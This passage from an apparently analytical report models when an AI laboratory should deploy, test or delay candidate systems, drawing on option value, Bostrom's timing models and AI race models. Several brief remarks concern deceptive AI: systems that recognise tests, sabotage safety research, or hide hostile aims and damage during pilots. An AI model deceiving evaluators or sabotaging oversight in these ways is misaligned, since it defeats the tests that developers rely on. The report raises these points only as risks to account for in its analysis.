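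None of these works compares several finished systems that a laboratory could deploy. Climate policy offers a closer model. Manski describes work with Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio that treats each of several credible climate models as possibly correct, instead of averaging them into one forecast. It uses minimax regret to balance the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. A laboratory could do the same with rival accounts of how hard alignment is. It would first have to get the supporters of each account to state what they expect from A, B and C, and it would have no equivalent of the temperature record to check those predictions against.

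## Deciding whether to wait

A committee that cannot agree on the odds can also put off the choice. During the delay, the laboratory may learn more about its current systems through testing, those systems may become safer, or better candidates may arrive. Each of these benefits needs a different calculation, but all carry the same risk that a rival may deploy its own system first and leave the laboratory with the fallback, worth 30 points.

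### Waiting to learn more

Suppose an experiment would show for certain whether alignment is easy or hard. The laboratory would choose C if alignment is easy, for 85.5 points, and A if it is hard, for 48. The two results are equally likely, so the average score is 66.75, compared with 58 for choosing B now. If *q* is the chance that the rival moves before the result arrives, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 66.75 + *q* × 30, which is more than 58 if *q* is below about 24 percent.

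A less accurate experiment justifies less risk. If it gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, C is worth 74.1 after an "easy" result. After a "hard" result, A is worth 49.8, just ahead of B. The average is 61.95, and the laboratory should wait only if *q* is below about 12 percent. In general:

**acceptable chance of losing = (value with the test − value of choosing now) ÷ (value with the test − value of the fallback)**

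The table applies the formula to these experiments and to the tests of C from the testing section. The last column gives the longest worthwhile wait if the hazard is 5 percent a month.

| Test | Value with the test | Acceptable chance of losing | Longest wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether C is aligned, perfect | 76.7 | 40% | 10 months |
| Whether C is aligned, 90% accurate | 72.3 | 34% | 8 months |
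| Whether alignment is easy, perfect | 66.75 | 24% | 5.3 months |
| Whether alignment is easy, 80% accurate | 61.95 | 12% | 2.6 months |
| Whether alignment is easy, 60% accurate | 58.95 | 3% | 0.7 months |

Testing C is more useful than finding out how hard alignment is. Even if alignment is hard, C has a 30 percent chance of being aligned, and only a test of C would show whether it is.

An experiment on the difficulty of alignment has no value here if it is less than about 53 percent accurate, because B remains the best choice whatever the result. A committee that wants more time should therefore write down what it would choose after each possible result, and if the choice is always the same, it should decide now.

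People who disagree about the candidates may still agree about waiting. The committee member who thinks alignment has a 15 percent chance of being easy prefers A, and the one who thinks the chance is 70 percent prefers C. To wait for an experiment that would show for certain how difficult alignment is, the first would accept up to an 18 percent chance of losing to the rival, and the second up to 13 percent. If the chance of losing is actually 10 percent, both should vote to wait.

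These figures are for a rival that moves without warning. If the laboratory would see the move coming and could deploy B in time, it would lose almost nothing by waiting, and any experiment that might change its choice would be worth waiting for. Keeping B ready to deploy at short notice therefore gives the laboratory more time to decide.

### Option value

Economists have studied this reasoning since the 1970s, at first to decide whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, noticed that a government that preserves a valley can still build a dam there later, but cannot get the valley back after building one. If people will learn more about the valley's value, preserving it has an extra benefit that a calculation based on today's averages leaves out.

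Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses that benefit as the difference between two ways of calculating:

**option value = average of the best choices − best of the average choices**

The first term applies when the decision maker learns the facts before choosing, and the second when they have to choose based on averages. In the running example, the terms are 66.75 and 58, so the option value is 8.75. The option value can never be negative, because the decision maker can always ignore what they learn. It also doesn't depend on the decision maker disliking risk.

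Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment. Suppose a factory costs 800 and would earn 100 this year. From next year on it will earn either 150 or 50 a year forever, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Building now is worth 100 + 100 ÷ 0.10 − 800 = 300, so the factory passes the usual test for an investment. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if earnings rise, which makes the factory worth 150 + 150 ÷ 0.10 − 800 = 850. Waiting is therefore worth half of 850, discounted by one year, or about 386. This is more than 300, so the firm should wait.

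Fisher argues that the two theories are formally equivalent, because postponing an investment has value only if the firm will learn something, and learning has value only if the firm can still act on it. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them more carefully. The environmental version measures the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, while the Dixit–Pindyck version measures the net value of postponing. If the laboratory has a 10 percent chance of losing to the rival during the experiment, the value of learning is still 8.75 points, but the net value of postponing is only about 5.1. The laboratory should use the net value to decide whether to wait.

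The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. If one is missing, the argument for delay fails. A laboratory that spends six months rereading the same test results gains no option value from the delay.

The original example also had only one irreversible action, building the dam. For the laboratory, waiting can be irreversible too, so irreversibility alone doesn't show that it should wait.

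### Waiting for systems to become safer

The laboratory may also use the time to make its systems safer. The simplest model of that decision assumes only two outcomes, success and catastrophe, and counts a disaster during the wait as a catastrophe too. Let *P* be the chance that a system launched now would succeed, and *h* the hazard. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until launch times *P*. A short delay lowers the first by the proportion *h* per unit of time and raises the second by whatever proportion *P* grows. So the rule is:

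**wait as long as the proportional growth in the chance of success is greater than the hazard**

Suppose a system has an 80 percent chance of success, and safety work adds two percentage points a year. That is proportional growth of 2 ÷ 80, or 2.5 percent a year, so waiting is right if the annual hazard is lower than that. Bostrom mentions an earlier model with the same condition.

If the risk of failure falls at a steady rate *g*, the condition gives the highest risk at which launching is right:

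**acceptable risk = h ÷ (h + g)**

If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the length of the wait depends on the hazard. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the acceptable risk is about 1 percent and the wait is about 30 years. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, the acceptable risk is about 9 percent and the wait is about 8 years.

If safety work makes no progress, *g* is zero and the acceptable risk under the formula is 100 percent. This is because a constant hazard will eventually destroy everything, so any gamble is better than waiting forever. That conclusion depends on the hazard never falling. If the world might become safer by other means, a long wait could still be right even without progress on AI safety.

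The result also depends on whose hazard goes into the formula. A government that fears losing a war might put its own hazard at 1 percent a year when the hazard to humanity as a whole is 0.1 percent. It would then launch at a risk of 9 percent, although the right limit for humanity is 1 percent. Some people conclude that publishing safety techniques could backfire, but in this model a technique does harm only if it cuts short a wait during which something better would have happened, such as an agreement between rivals. For example, if the risk is 15 percent, the government waits only about five years and then launches at 9 percent. If a new technique cuts the risk from 15 percent to 5, it launches at once.

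The laboratory in the running example can wait longer than the simple rule implies, because it still gets 30 points if it loses to the rival. With a hazard of 5 percent a month, another month of work on B is worthwhile if it raises confidence in B by at least about 1.8 percentage points. If losing left the laboratory with nothing, the month would have to raise confidence by about 3.8 points.

### Waiting for better candidates

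A laboratory that expects new systems needs a standard for accepting one. Suppose it will see three systems, one a month, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100. It has to accept or reject each system when it appears, cannot go back to one it rejected, and gets the fallback of 30 if it rejects all three.

The calculation works backward from the last month, when the laboratory should accept any system worth more than the fallback's 30. Before it sees that last system, it has a 30 percent chance of ending up with the fallback and a 70 percent chance of getting a system worth 65 on average. The expected value of waiting for the last month is therefore 54.5, and in the second month the laboratory should accept only a system worth more than that. The same reasoning gives a threshold of 64.9 for the first month.

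| Month | Accept a system worth more than |
| --- | --- |
| First | 64.9 |
| Second | 54.5 |
| Third | 30 |

The laboratory would therefore reject a system as good as B, at 58, in the first month but accept it in the second, because fewer chances remain to find a better one. If there is also a 5 percent chance each month that the rival moves before the next system arrives, the thresholds drop a little, to 62.5, 53.3 and 30.

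The fixed end date causes most of the decline. If new systems keep arriving indefinitely and the hazard stays at 5 percent a month, the threshold stays at 77.6, because the laboratory's prospects are the same every month. So a committee should lower its standards as a known end date approaches, but not merely because it has waited a long time.

The rule against going back is also unrealistic for most AI systems. A laboratory usually keeps its old models, as the company in *AI 2027* kept Agent-3. If it can return to them and there is no hazard, it should look at all three systems and take the best, which yields 75.2 on average instead of 71. With a hazard of 5 percent a month, it should stop early only for a system worth at least 77.6, and otherwise use the best one it has when time runs out. The falling thresholds apply when rejecting a candidate means losing it, for instance because an outside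 developer withdraws an offer.

In both versions the laboratory knows in advance how good new systems tend to be. In practice it also learns from the first few systems what to expect. The table lists true values, but the laboratory sees only test scores, which tend to overstate how good the newest candidates are.

### Bostrom's timing models

Bostrom applies the trade-off between safety and delay to superintelligence in much more detail. In his simplest calculation, launching now is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below about 97 percent, but the only alternative considered is never launching. His later models also allow launching at a chosen date.

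In the first of these, people die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year before launch and 0.07 percent a year after a successful one. Safety work lowers the risk of failure by a fixed percentage each year. The table shows the best waiting times in a version that discounts future years of life by 3 percent a year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk 5% now | Risk 20% now | Risk 50% now | Risk 95% now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
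| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29.1 years | 92.9 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

A long wait is unnecessary when progress is very fast and often pointless when it is very slow. Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily.

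The table doesn't show how much risk remains at launch. In this model the best moment to launch is when:

**risk = (death rate before launch − death rate after) ÷ (death rate before launch + discount rate + rate of safety progress)**

If risk falls by 10 percent a year, the formula gives a risk of about 15 percent. Someone who starts at 50 percent and waits the recommended 11.3 years would still be taking about a one-in-seven chance of killing everyone. The formula has nearly the same form as *h* ÷ (*h* + *g*), with the ordinary death rate of individuals replacing the hazard to humanity.

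Other assumptions move the date by a few years. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, the best wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, and if it is ten times as good, to 4.1. This effect has a limit, because even an infinitely good future is worth nothing to people who die in a failed launch. With these death and discount rates and a 10 percent yearly fall in risk, immediate launch is never best if the risk is above about 34 percent, however good the future would be. Slower safety progress raises that threshold. People who value the thousandth year of life less than the next one have reason to wait longer. With a typical degree of this preference, the 6.7-year wait becomes 8.4 years.

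**A pause after the system exists.** So far safety has improved at a constant rate. Bostrom argues that progress will be moderate before a superintelligence is ready to launch, because researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. He divides what follows into four periods:

1. For weeks or months, progress is very rapid, because researchers can finally examine the real system.
2. For about a year it remains fast, with help from advanced AI tools.
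3. For several years it returns to roughly the earlier pace.
4. After that it is very slow and depends on fundamental research.

Bostrom, whose motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", finds that in most of his scenarios the best plan is to pause for months or a few years once the system exists, collect the rapid gains, and end the pause when they run out. It can even be right to speed up development beforehand to reach this productive period sooner.

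This conclusion assumes a burst of safety progress for which there is no direct evidence. The actual system is surely easier to study than one that doesn't exist. But it may also be better than its predecessors at recognising tests and may be able to sabotage the research, which would make the early period less productive. Hurrying towards the system also leaves researchers less time to prepare for that period.

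**A policy instead of a date.** Bostrom's most elaborate model treats safety work and safety testing separately. When the system is ready, nobody knows whether its risk of catastrophe is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and each is equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

The average risk at the start is 50 percent. If the developers ran the first test before any safety work, a pass would lower that average to about 20 percent and a failure would raise it to about 80. With a fixed launch date, they couldn't act on this difference. The best plan is a rule for whether to launch or keep working, based on the time and the record of passes and failures so far. Under this rule, they launch early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures. Compared with the best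 fixed date, the rule sometimes shortens the expected wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch.

The tests in this model are more reliable than real ones, because no system recognises them and repeated tests don't share a weakness. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

In the models, someone can simply set the launch date, but Bostrom warns that a real pause might come too early and discredit later ones, move the work to less careful developers, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. He sees fewer of these dangers when a leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, shorter than many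 of the pauses in his tables.

### Objections to Bostrom's paper

The most common objection is that the models include only people who are already alive. Ordinary death gives these people a strong reason to hurry, since many of them would die during a 20-year wait and lose the chance of a much longer life. For humanity as a whole, new generations replace those who die, so the relevant hazard is the chance of human extinction. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year and AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the acceptable risk is about 1 percent and the wait is about 38 years instead of 11.

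Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a longer wait. In the version without discounting, someone who starts from the same 50 percent risk should wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of about 19 percent. If people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait 19.6 years and launch at about 6 percent, reducing the remaining risk by about two thirds.

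Bostrom has replied that he wouldn't endorse the narrow view as the whole truth, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers should work out what each part implies. He also points out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but a government can spend little on distant generations and still refuse to risk their never existing. Bostrom had planned a companion analysis that would count future generations, but set it aside because the paper was already long. Without that analysis, the paper's waiting times are closer to a lower limit than to a recommendation.

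Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. His simplest calculation would then treat a 97 percent chance that everybody dies together the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the remaining 3 percent very long lives. Most people would find the second monstrous, and the first is arguably worse, because it probably leaves nobody to carry on. The objection also applies to the later models, where a 15 percent risk at launch would correspond to killing 15 percent of humanity for certain.

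He answers that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He adds that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These distinctions are reasonable, but they mean that a government couldn't decide when to launch from life expectancy alone and would need some further principle before it used the tables.

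A third objection is that the launch might never come. If the best wait is three years this year, it seems it should also be three years next year, because the people then alive will again have about 40 years left. The objection is wrong about the basic model, because the risk will have fallen by then. With a risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 11.3 years today and 10.3 years a year from now.

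Bostrom describes two other reasons that delay could still become endless. People tend to exaggerate drawbacks they are about to face, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. And if leaders are always healthy and not very old, each new group may have its own reasons to wait for decades. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body.

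Bostrom also says little about other ways to live longer. He accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a much longer wait, and suggests that launching in 50 years might make sense if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90 percent within five years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, so his main results assume that only superintelligence can free people from ordinary mortality. He also treats death as the worst outcome in his models. If a failed launch could lead to something worse, the acceptable risks would be lower.

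The Swedish mathematician Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the models measure well-being and mostly ignore what people want. He expects that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He also thinks that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that the paper he is criticizing doesn't mention consent.

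Häggström also distrusts the paper's caveats. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy, but Häggström fears that AI companies will use it to justify hurrying while Bostrom can deny having recommended that. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which half of an analysis they publish first. Some of Bostrom's earlier papers gave future generations enormous weight, so he has presented both sides over his career. But someone who reads only this paper could easily miss how much its results depend on leaving those generations out.

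The argument about consent is harder to answer, because better numbers would not address it. But it has its own difficulty. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A majority that votes to wait would be deciding for them too, and some of them would die during the delay. However, a launch without consent could kill everyone, including those who wanted to wait, and no later vote could correct it.

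### Learning by using the system

Bostrom's models and the laboratory's experiments both assume that people can learn about a system without deploying it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a whole economy that learns about the risks of a new technology over time. They find that adoption should be gradual. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, faster growth in the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

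Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that whether to wait depends on where knowledge of a system's harms comes from. Some harms may appear only when many people use the system. For instance, a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once it is widely used.

His model has two periods. Suppose in each period, full use of an AI brings a benefit of 1 but may do damage of 3. If the damage is real, the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the level of use in that period, as a share of full use. Without discounting, someone who could not learn whether the damage is real should use the AI only if the chance of damage is below one third.

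Now suppose that people can learn from using the AI and can also withdraw it. If the chance of damage is 40 percent, full use in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But it shows whether the AI causes damage, so people can withdraw it if it does, and the second period has a 60 percent chance of a benefit of 1. The average total is a gain of 0.4, so using the AI now is right despite the expected loss in the first period. The chance of damage below which immediate full use is worthwhile rises from one third to one half.

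If nobody can withdraw the AI, the answer is a partial start. With a 30 percent chance of damage, someone who could learn nothing would use it fully at once, but someone who can learn should begin at about 58 percent of full use. With a 34 percent chance, the one who can't learn wouldn't use it at all, and the one who can should begin at about 49 percent. The possibility of learning makes optimists slower and mild pessimists faster. Gans summarises the effects on first-period use like this:

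| | People can withdraw the AI | People cannot withdraw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning requires use | More use | Less for optimists, more for some pessimists |
| Learning comes with time | No change | Less for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Gans has ordinary harms in mind, such as lost jobs and misinformation, and the argument does not carry over easily to catastrophic ones. People can learn from damage only if they survive it, and the lesson helps only if they can still respond. Gans also assumes that a period without visible damage is a good sign, which it would not be with a scheming system. Learning about a system like candidate C by using it makes sense only while the possible damage is small and the system can certainly be withdrawn.

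### Piloting before committing

A small trial may give some of the benefits of using a system without the full commitment. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a company that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. Deploying earns money at once but ties the company to technology that will age. If the company waits, it can still choose later, but its staff learn nothing in the meantime. A pilot costs money without earning any, but the company learns how to use AI well and can decide later whether to deploy.

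These invented figures show how the model works. An AI system would earn the company 50 this year. Next year's technology is equally likely to earn 50 or 150. Setting up a system costs 90. If the company deploys now, it gets only a fifth of any improvement unless it pays to set up again.

- **Deploying now** earns 50 this year and an average of 60 next year, or 20 after the set-up cost.
- **Waiting** leads the company to deploy only if the better technology arrives, for a gain of 60 half the time, or 30 on average.
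- **A pilot** costs 10 and makes next year's system earn 40 percent more. Half the time the company gains 210 − 90 = 120, so the pilot is worth 60 − 10 = 50.

The pilot is the best choice because the skills it builds are worth 30 on average and cost 10. If it taught the company nothing it could use later, waiting would be better, even with the same uncertainty.

If next year's technology improves by 20 in either case, deploying now gains 4 points, waiting gains 10 and the pilot gains 18. So faster progress makes AI more valuable but makes deploying now relatively less attractive. This changes if the company builds its system so that it can swap in new models cheaply. With the original figures, deploying now becomes the best choice once the system captures more than 80 percent of any improvement.

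Unlike Tewari's company, the laboratory is in a race and its pilot could cause a disaster, so its calculation has to include both dangers. Suppose that the laboratory would learn as much from a one-month pilot of C on limited tasks as from the 90 percent test, and that the hazard is 5 percent a month. The pilot is then worth 0.95 × 72.3 + 0.05 × 30, or about 70 points, compared with 58 for choosing B now. It would still be worthwhile if it had up to about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the laboratory would learn only as much as from the 60 percent experiment on how hard alignment is, the pilot would be worth 57.5, and deploying B at once would be better.

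The pilot's value therefore depends mainly on how well C's behaviour on limited tasks predicts what it would do with more power. An honest mistake or a lack of skill will probably show up in a month of ordinary work, but hostile aims may stay hidden.

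## Judging a deadline set by rivals

The main drawback of a month of testing is that a rival may deploy during that month. So far this report has represented the rival with two fixed numbers, a hazard of 5 percent a month and a fallback worth 30 points. But rivals are people facing the same decision, and what they do depends partly on what they expect the laboratory to do. A laboratory that takes the deadline as given may rush out a system it would otherwise reject, so it should examine those two numbers as closely as its candidate systems.

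### Checking the deadline

How much the laboratory loses by coming second depends on how good the rival's system is. Waiting for the 90 percent accurate test of C is worthwhile as long as the laboratory's chance of losing the race is below 34 percent. That limit rises to 52 percent if the rival's system is worth 45 points instead of 30, and falls to 23 percent if it is worth 10. So the rival's system needs its own row in the table, with a confidence and a fidelity, even if both are rough guesses.

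Assuming a constant monthly risk that the rival deploys first can also misrepresent the timing. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rival will deploy in two months, and otherwise it needs a year. A one-month test then adds no risk of the rival deploying first. A three-month test and an eleven-month test carry the same 20 percent risk, so a laboratory willing to test for more than two months has no reason to hurry for the rest of the year.

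A rival that is able to deploy may still hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. If the trailing state is not very capable, or the competitors are only moderately hostile, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The laboratory therefore needs to know about its rival's intentions as well as its progress.

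Governments have made large mistakes about both. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recall in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about his factories' output. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Fear of a German atomic bomb also drove the United States to build its own, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

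The laboratory should also ask whether going first would stop the rival. Suppose the rival's system scores 30 points because it is equally likely to cause a catastrophe or produce an outcome worth 60, and the rival will deploy it even if the laboratory has already deployed B. If the two systems fail independently, B's 58 points fall to 29, about the same as letting the rival go ahead alone. Going first helps only if the first system can prevent the second from doing harm, or if deploying it persuades the rival to stop.

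### Why racing teams cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of how competition erodes precautions. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

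A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the *enmity* between the teams. If the enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and know each other's capability, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could win by choosing a level just under 0.5. That would give it nearly a 50 percent chance of success instead of none, so the leader has to cut its own safety. It can stop at 0.3, because the other team could then win only by dropping all its precautions, which would make disaster certain. The leader wins the race and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 and the same lead, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.6.

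The outcome changes if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then gamble and strong ones can afford to be careful, so most of the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. If teams don't even know their own capability, none can tell whether cutting corners would decide the race. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Highest possible capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
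| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is lowest under ignorance in every row. Lower enmity reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. So does a higher µ, because cutting corners matters less when capabilities differ widely. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, the figures in the second row become 60, 67 and 67 percent.

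This is consistent with the rule that option value is never negative, because that rule applies to someone deciding without rivals. In a race, the rival also responds to what it knows about the laboratory, and both can end up worse off.

Emery-Xu and colleagues question the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a lead only improves the odds:

**leader's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))**

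Here the lead is the difference in scores, and *m* measures how decisive small leads are. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 percent if it is 6, and 99 percent if it is 50.

In this model, when capabilities become public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The added danger outweighs the benefit only if small leads are decisive. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when the decisiveness parameter *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is lower. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

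They illustrate the two effects with historical examples. Accurate information about Soviet missiles might have slowed the American build-up. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect, because it showed the United States that the race was close. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he hurried it after Sputnik, and it launched its first satellite four months later. These cases show that both effects can happen, but they are too few to show how often each does.

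Nobody can measure *m* directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states consider a race decisive when they are confident about the remaining steps. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily to speed up the work. If AI follows the same pattern, sharing information about capabilities will become riskier as developers become surer of the remaining steps.

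A laboratory's policy of revealing a large lead and hiding a small one works only until rivals notice it, because they can then infer from the laboratory's silence that the race is close. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

### Whether a bigger catastrophe deters

Many people expect that a large enough danger would restrain everyone, as the fear of retaliation restrained the nuclear powers. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In Tan's model, the first of two players to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π its system is aligned and earns a prize *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the two positions are worth:

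**leading = πV − (1 − π)D − I**

**following = −(1 − π)D**

The catastrophe harms the follower as much as the leader, so it cancels out when we subtract the follower's position from the leader's. The advantage of leading is πV − I, however large *D* is.

Suppose *V* is 100, *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and *D* is 1,000. Leading is then worth −130 and following −200, so a player who has to choose between them will deploy and expect to lose 130. If *D* is 10,000, leading is worth −1,930 and following −2,000, so leading is still better by 70.

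Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players deploy despite an expected loss. With *D* at 1,000, leading is better than following for any prize above 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 262.5, and the prize covers both players' losses only above 512.5. A worse catastrophe widens the region. With *D* at 10,000, leading is still better than following above 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 2,512.5.

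The algebra is correct, but a follower is someone whose rival has already deployed. A player who is still deciding has to compare deploying with waiting, and the rival may wait too. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if the player waits, and suppose that waiting is otherwise worth 0. Waiting is then worth −q(1 − π)D, and the comparison becomes:

**gain from deploying = πV − I − (1 − q)(1 − π)D**

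The catastrophe term cancels out only if *q* is 1. If *D* is 1,000, the gain from deploying is 70 − 200(1 − *q*), so deploying is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.65.

| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Value of deploying | Value of following | Deploying pays if q is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 10 | −60 | any value |
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 65% |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 96.5% |

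So the size of the catastrophe does deter a laboratory from deploying, unless its rival is certain to deploy. Tan's comparison with a nuclear standoff is the case where *q* is 0. A country that does not strike first survives, and a more destructive war raises the prize needed to justify a first strike. Tan puts AI at the other extreme, where *q* is 1, because the race is already under way and the rival's advance is the default. A laboratory should check this claim about *q* against evidence about its actual rivals.

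The claim is more plausible when there are many rivals. If each of five rivals independently has a 20 percent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent, just enough to justify deploying when *D* is 1,000. But the formula leaves out what the player could do with the extra time. If the player could use it to raise π to 0.95 and then deploy, waiting would be worth 35 whenever the rival held back, and *q* would have to be above 70 percent to justify deploying immediately.

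If both players face these figures, each one's *q* depends on the other's decision. They will both wait if they expect restraint and both hurry if they expect a launch, so either expectation can be self-fulfilling. In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing is best whatever the other player does, which is true here only if *D* is below 350. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common argument that "if we don't build it, they will". Tan acknowledges a 2025 RAND model in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first, but replies that the model describes the situation before a race begins.

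The same disagreement affects what to expect after a smaller AI disaster. Tan predicts that such a "warning shot" would not slow the race, because it would only raise people's estimates of *D*. Those estimates matter if *q* is below 1. A tenfold increase in *D* would raise the required *q* from 65 to 96.5 percent. If the disaster instead lowered π from 0.8 to 0.7, the required *q* would be 80 percent. But a warning shot could speed up the race if it convinced each side that the other was about to rush.

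### Thinking one's own system is safer

The calculation so far gives both players the same chance of building an aligned system. Someone who thinks the rival's chance is lower has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the *saviour premium*:

**advantage of leading = πV − I + D × (own chance of alignment − rival's chance)**

If a laboratory gives its own system an 80 percent chance and the rival's 70 percent, the premium of 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 raises the advantage of leading from 70 to 170. Deploying is then worthwhile if *q* is above 43 percent, rather than 65 percent. Expecting a worse catastrophe now gives the laboratory more reason to deploy first, so the people most afraid of disaster may be the most eager to race. Tan reads statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

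The formula can also support waiting. If the rival's system has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, the laboratory's expected loss is at most 100 if it waits and 130 if it deploys, so it should wait even if the rival is certain to deploy. A laboratory that argues for going first should therefore be able to say what evidence would persuade it that the rival's system was safer.

If two laboratories each believe their own system is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose each system has a 75 percent chance of being aligned, but each laboratory gives its own 80 percent and the other's 70. Both should wait unless *q* is above 74 percent, but their mistaken estimates will lead both to deploy if *q* is above 43 percent. When *q* is between those figures, errors of five points are enough to start a race that neither laboratory should want.

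Mistakes can cause premature deployment even without self-flattery or selfishness. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take some action alone, and each estimates its value with a random error. The action happens if even one member overrates it enough, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

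Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 percent with four people and 58 percent with five.

One of their examples involves a deadline. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an enormous explosion possible, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project.

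Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence, or each can require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, where the action is equally likely to be good or bad, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, instead of 0. Similarly, a bidder at an auction might bid low because winning suggests they overestimated the prize.

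Others with similar systems are holding back, which gives the laboratory evidence against deploying. The curse also affects the laboratory's estimate of *q*, because the most optimistic competitor sets the deadline, even if the typical competitor is cautious.

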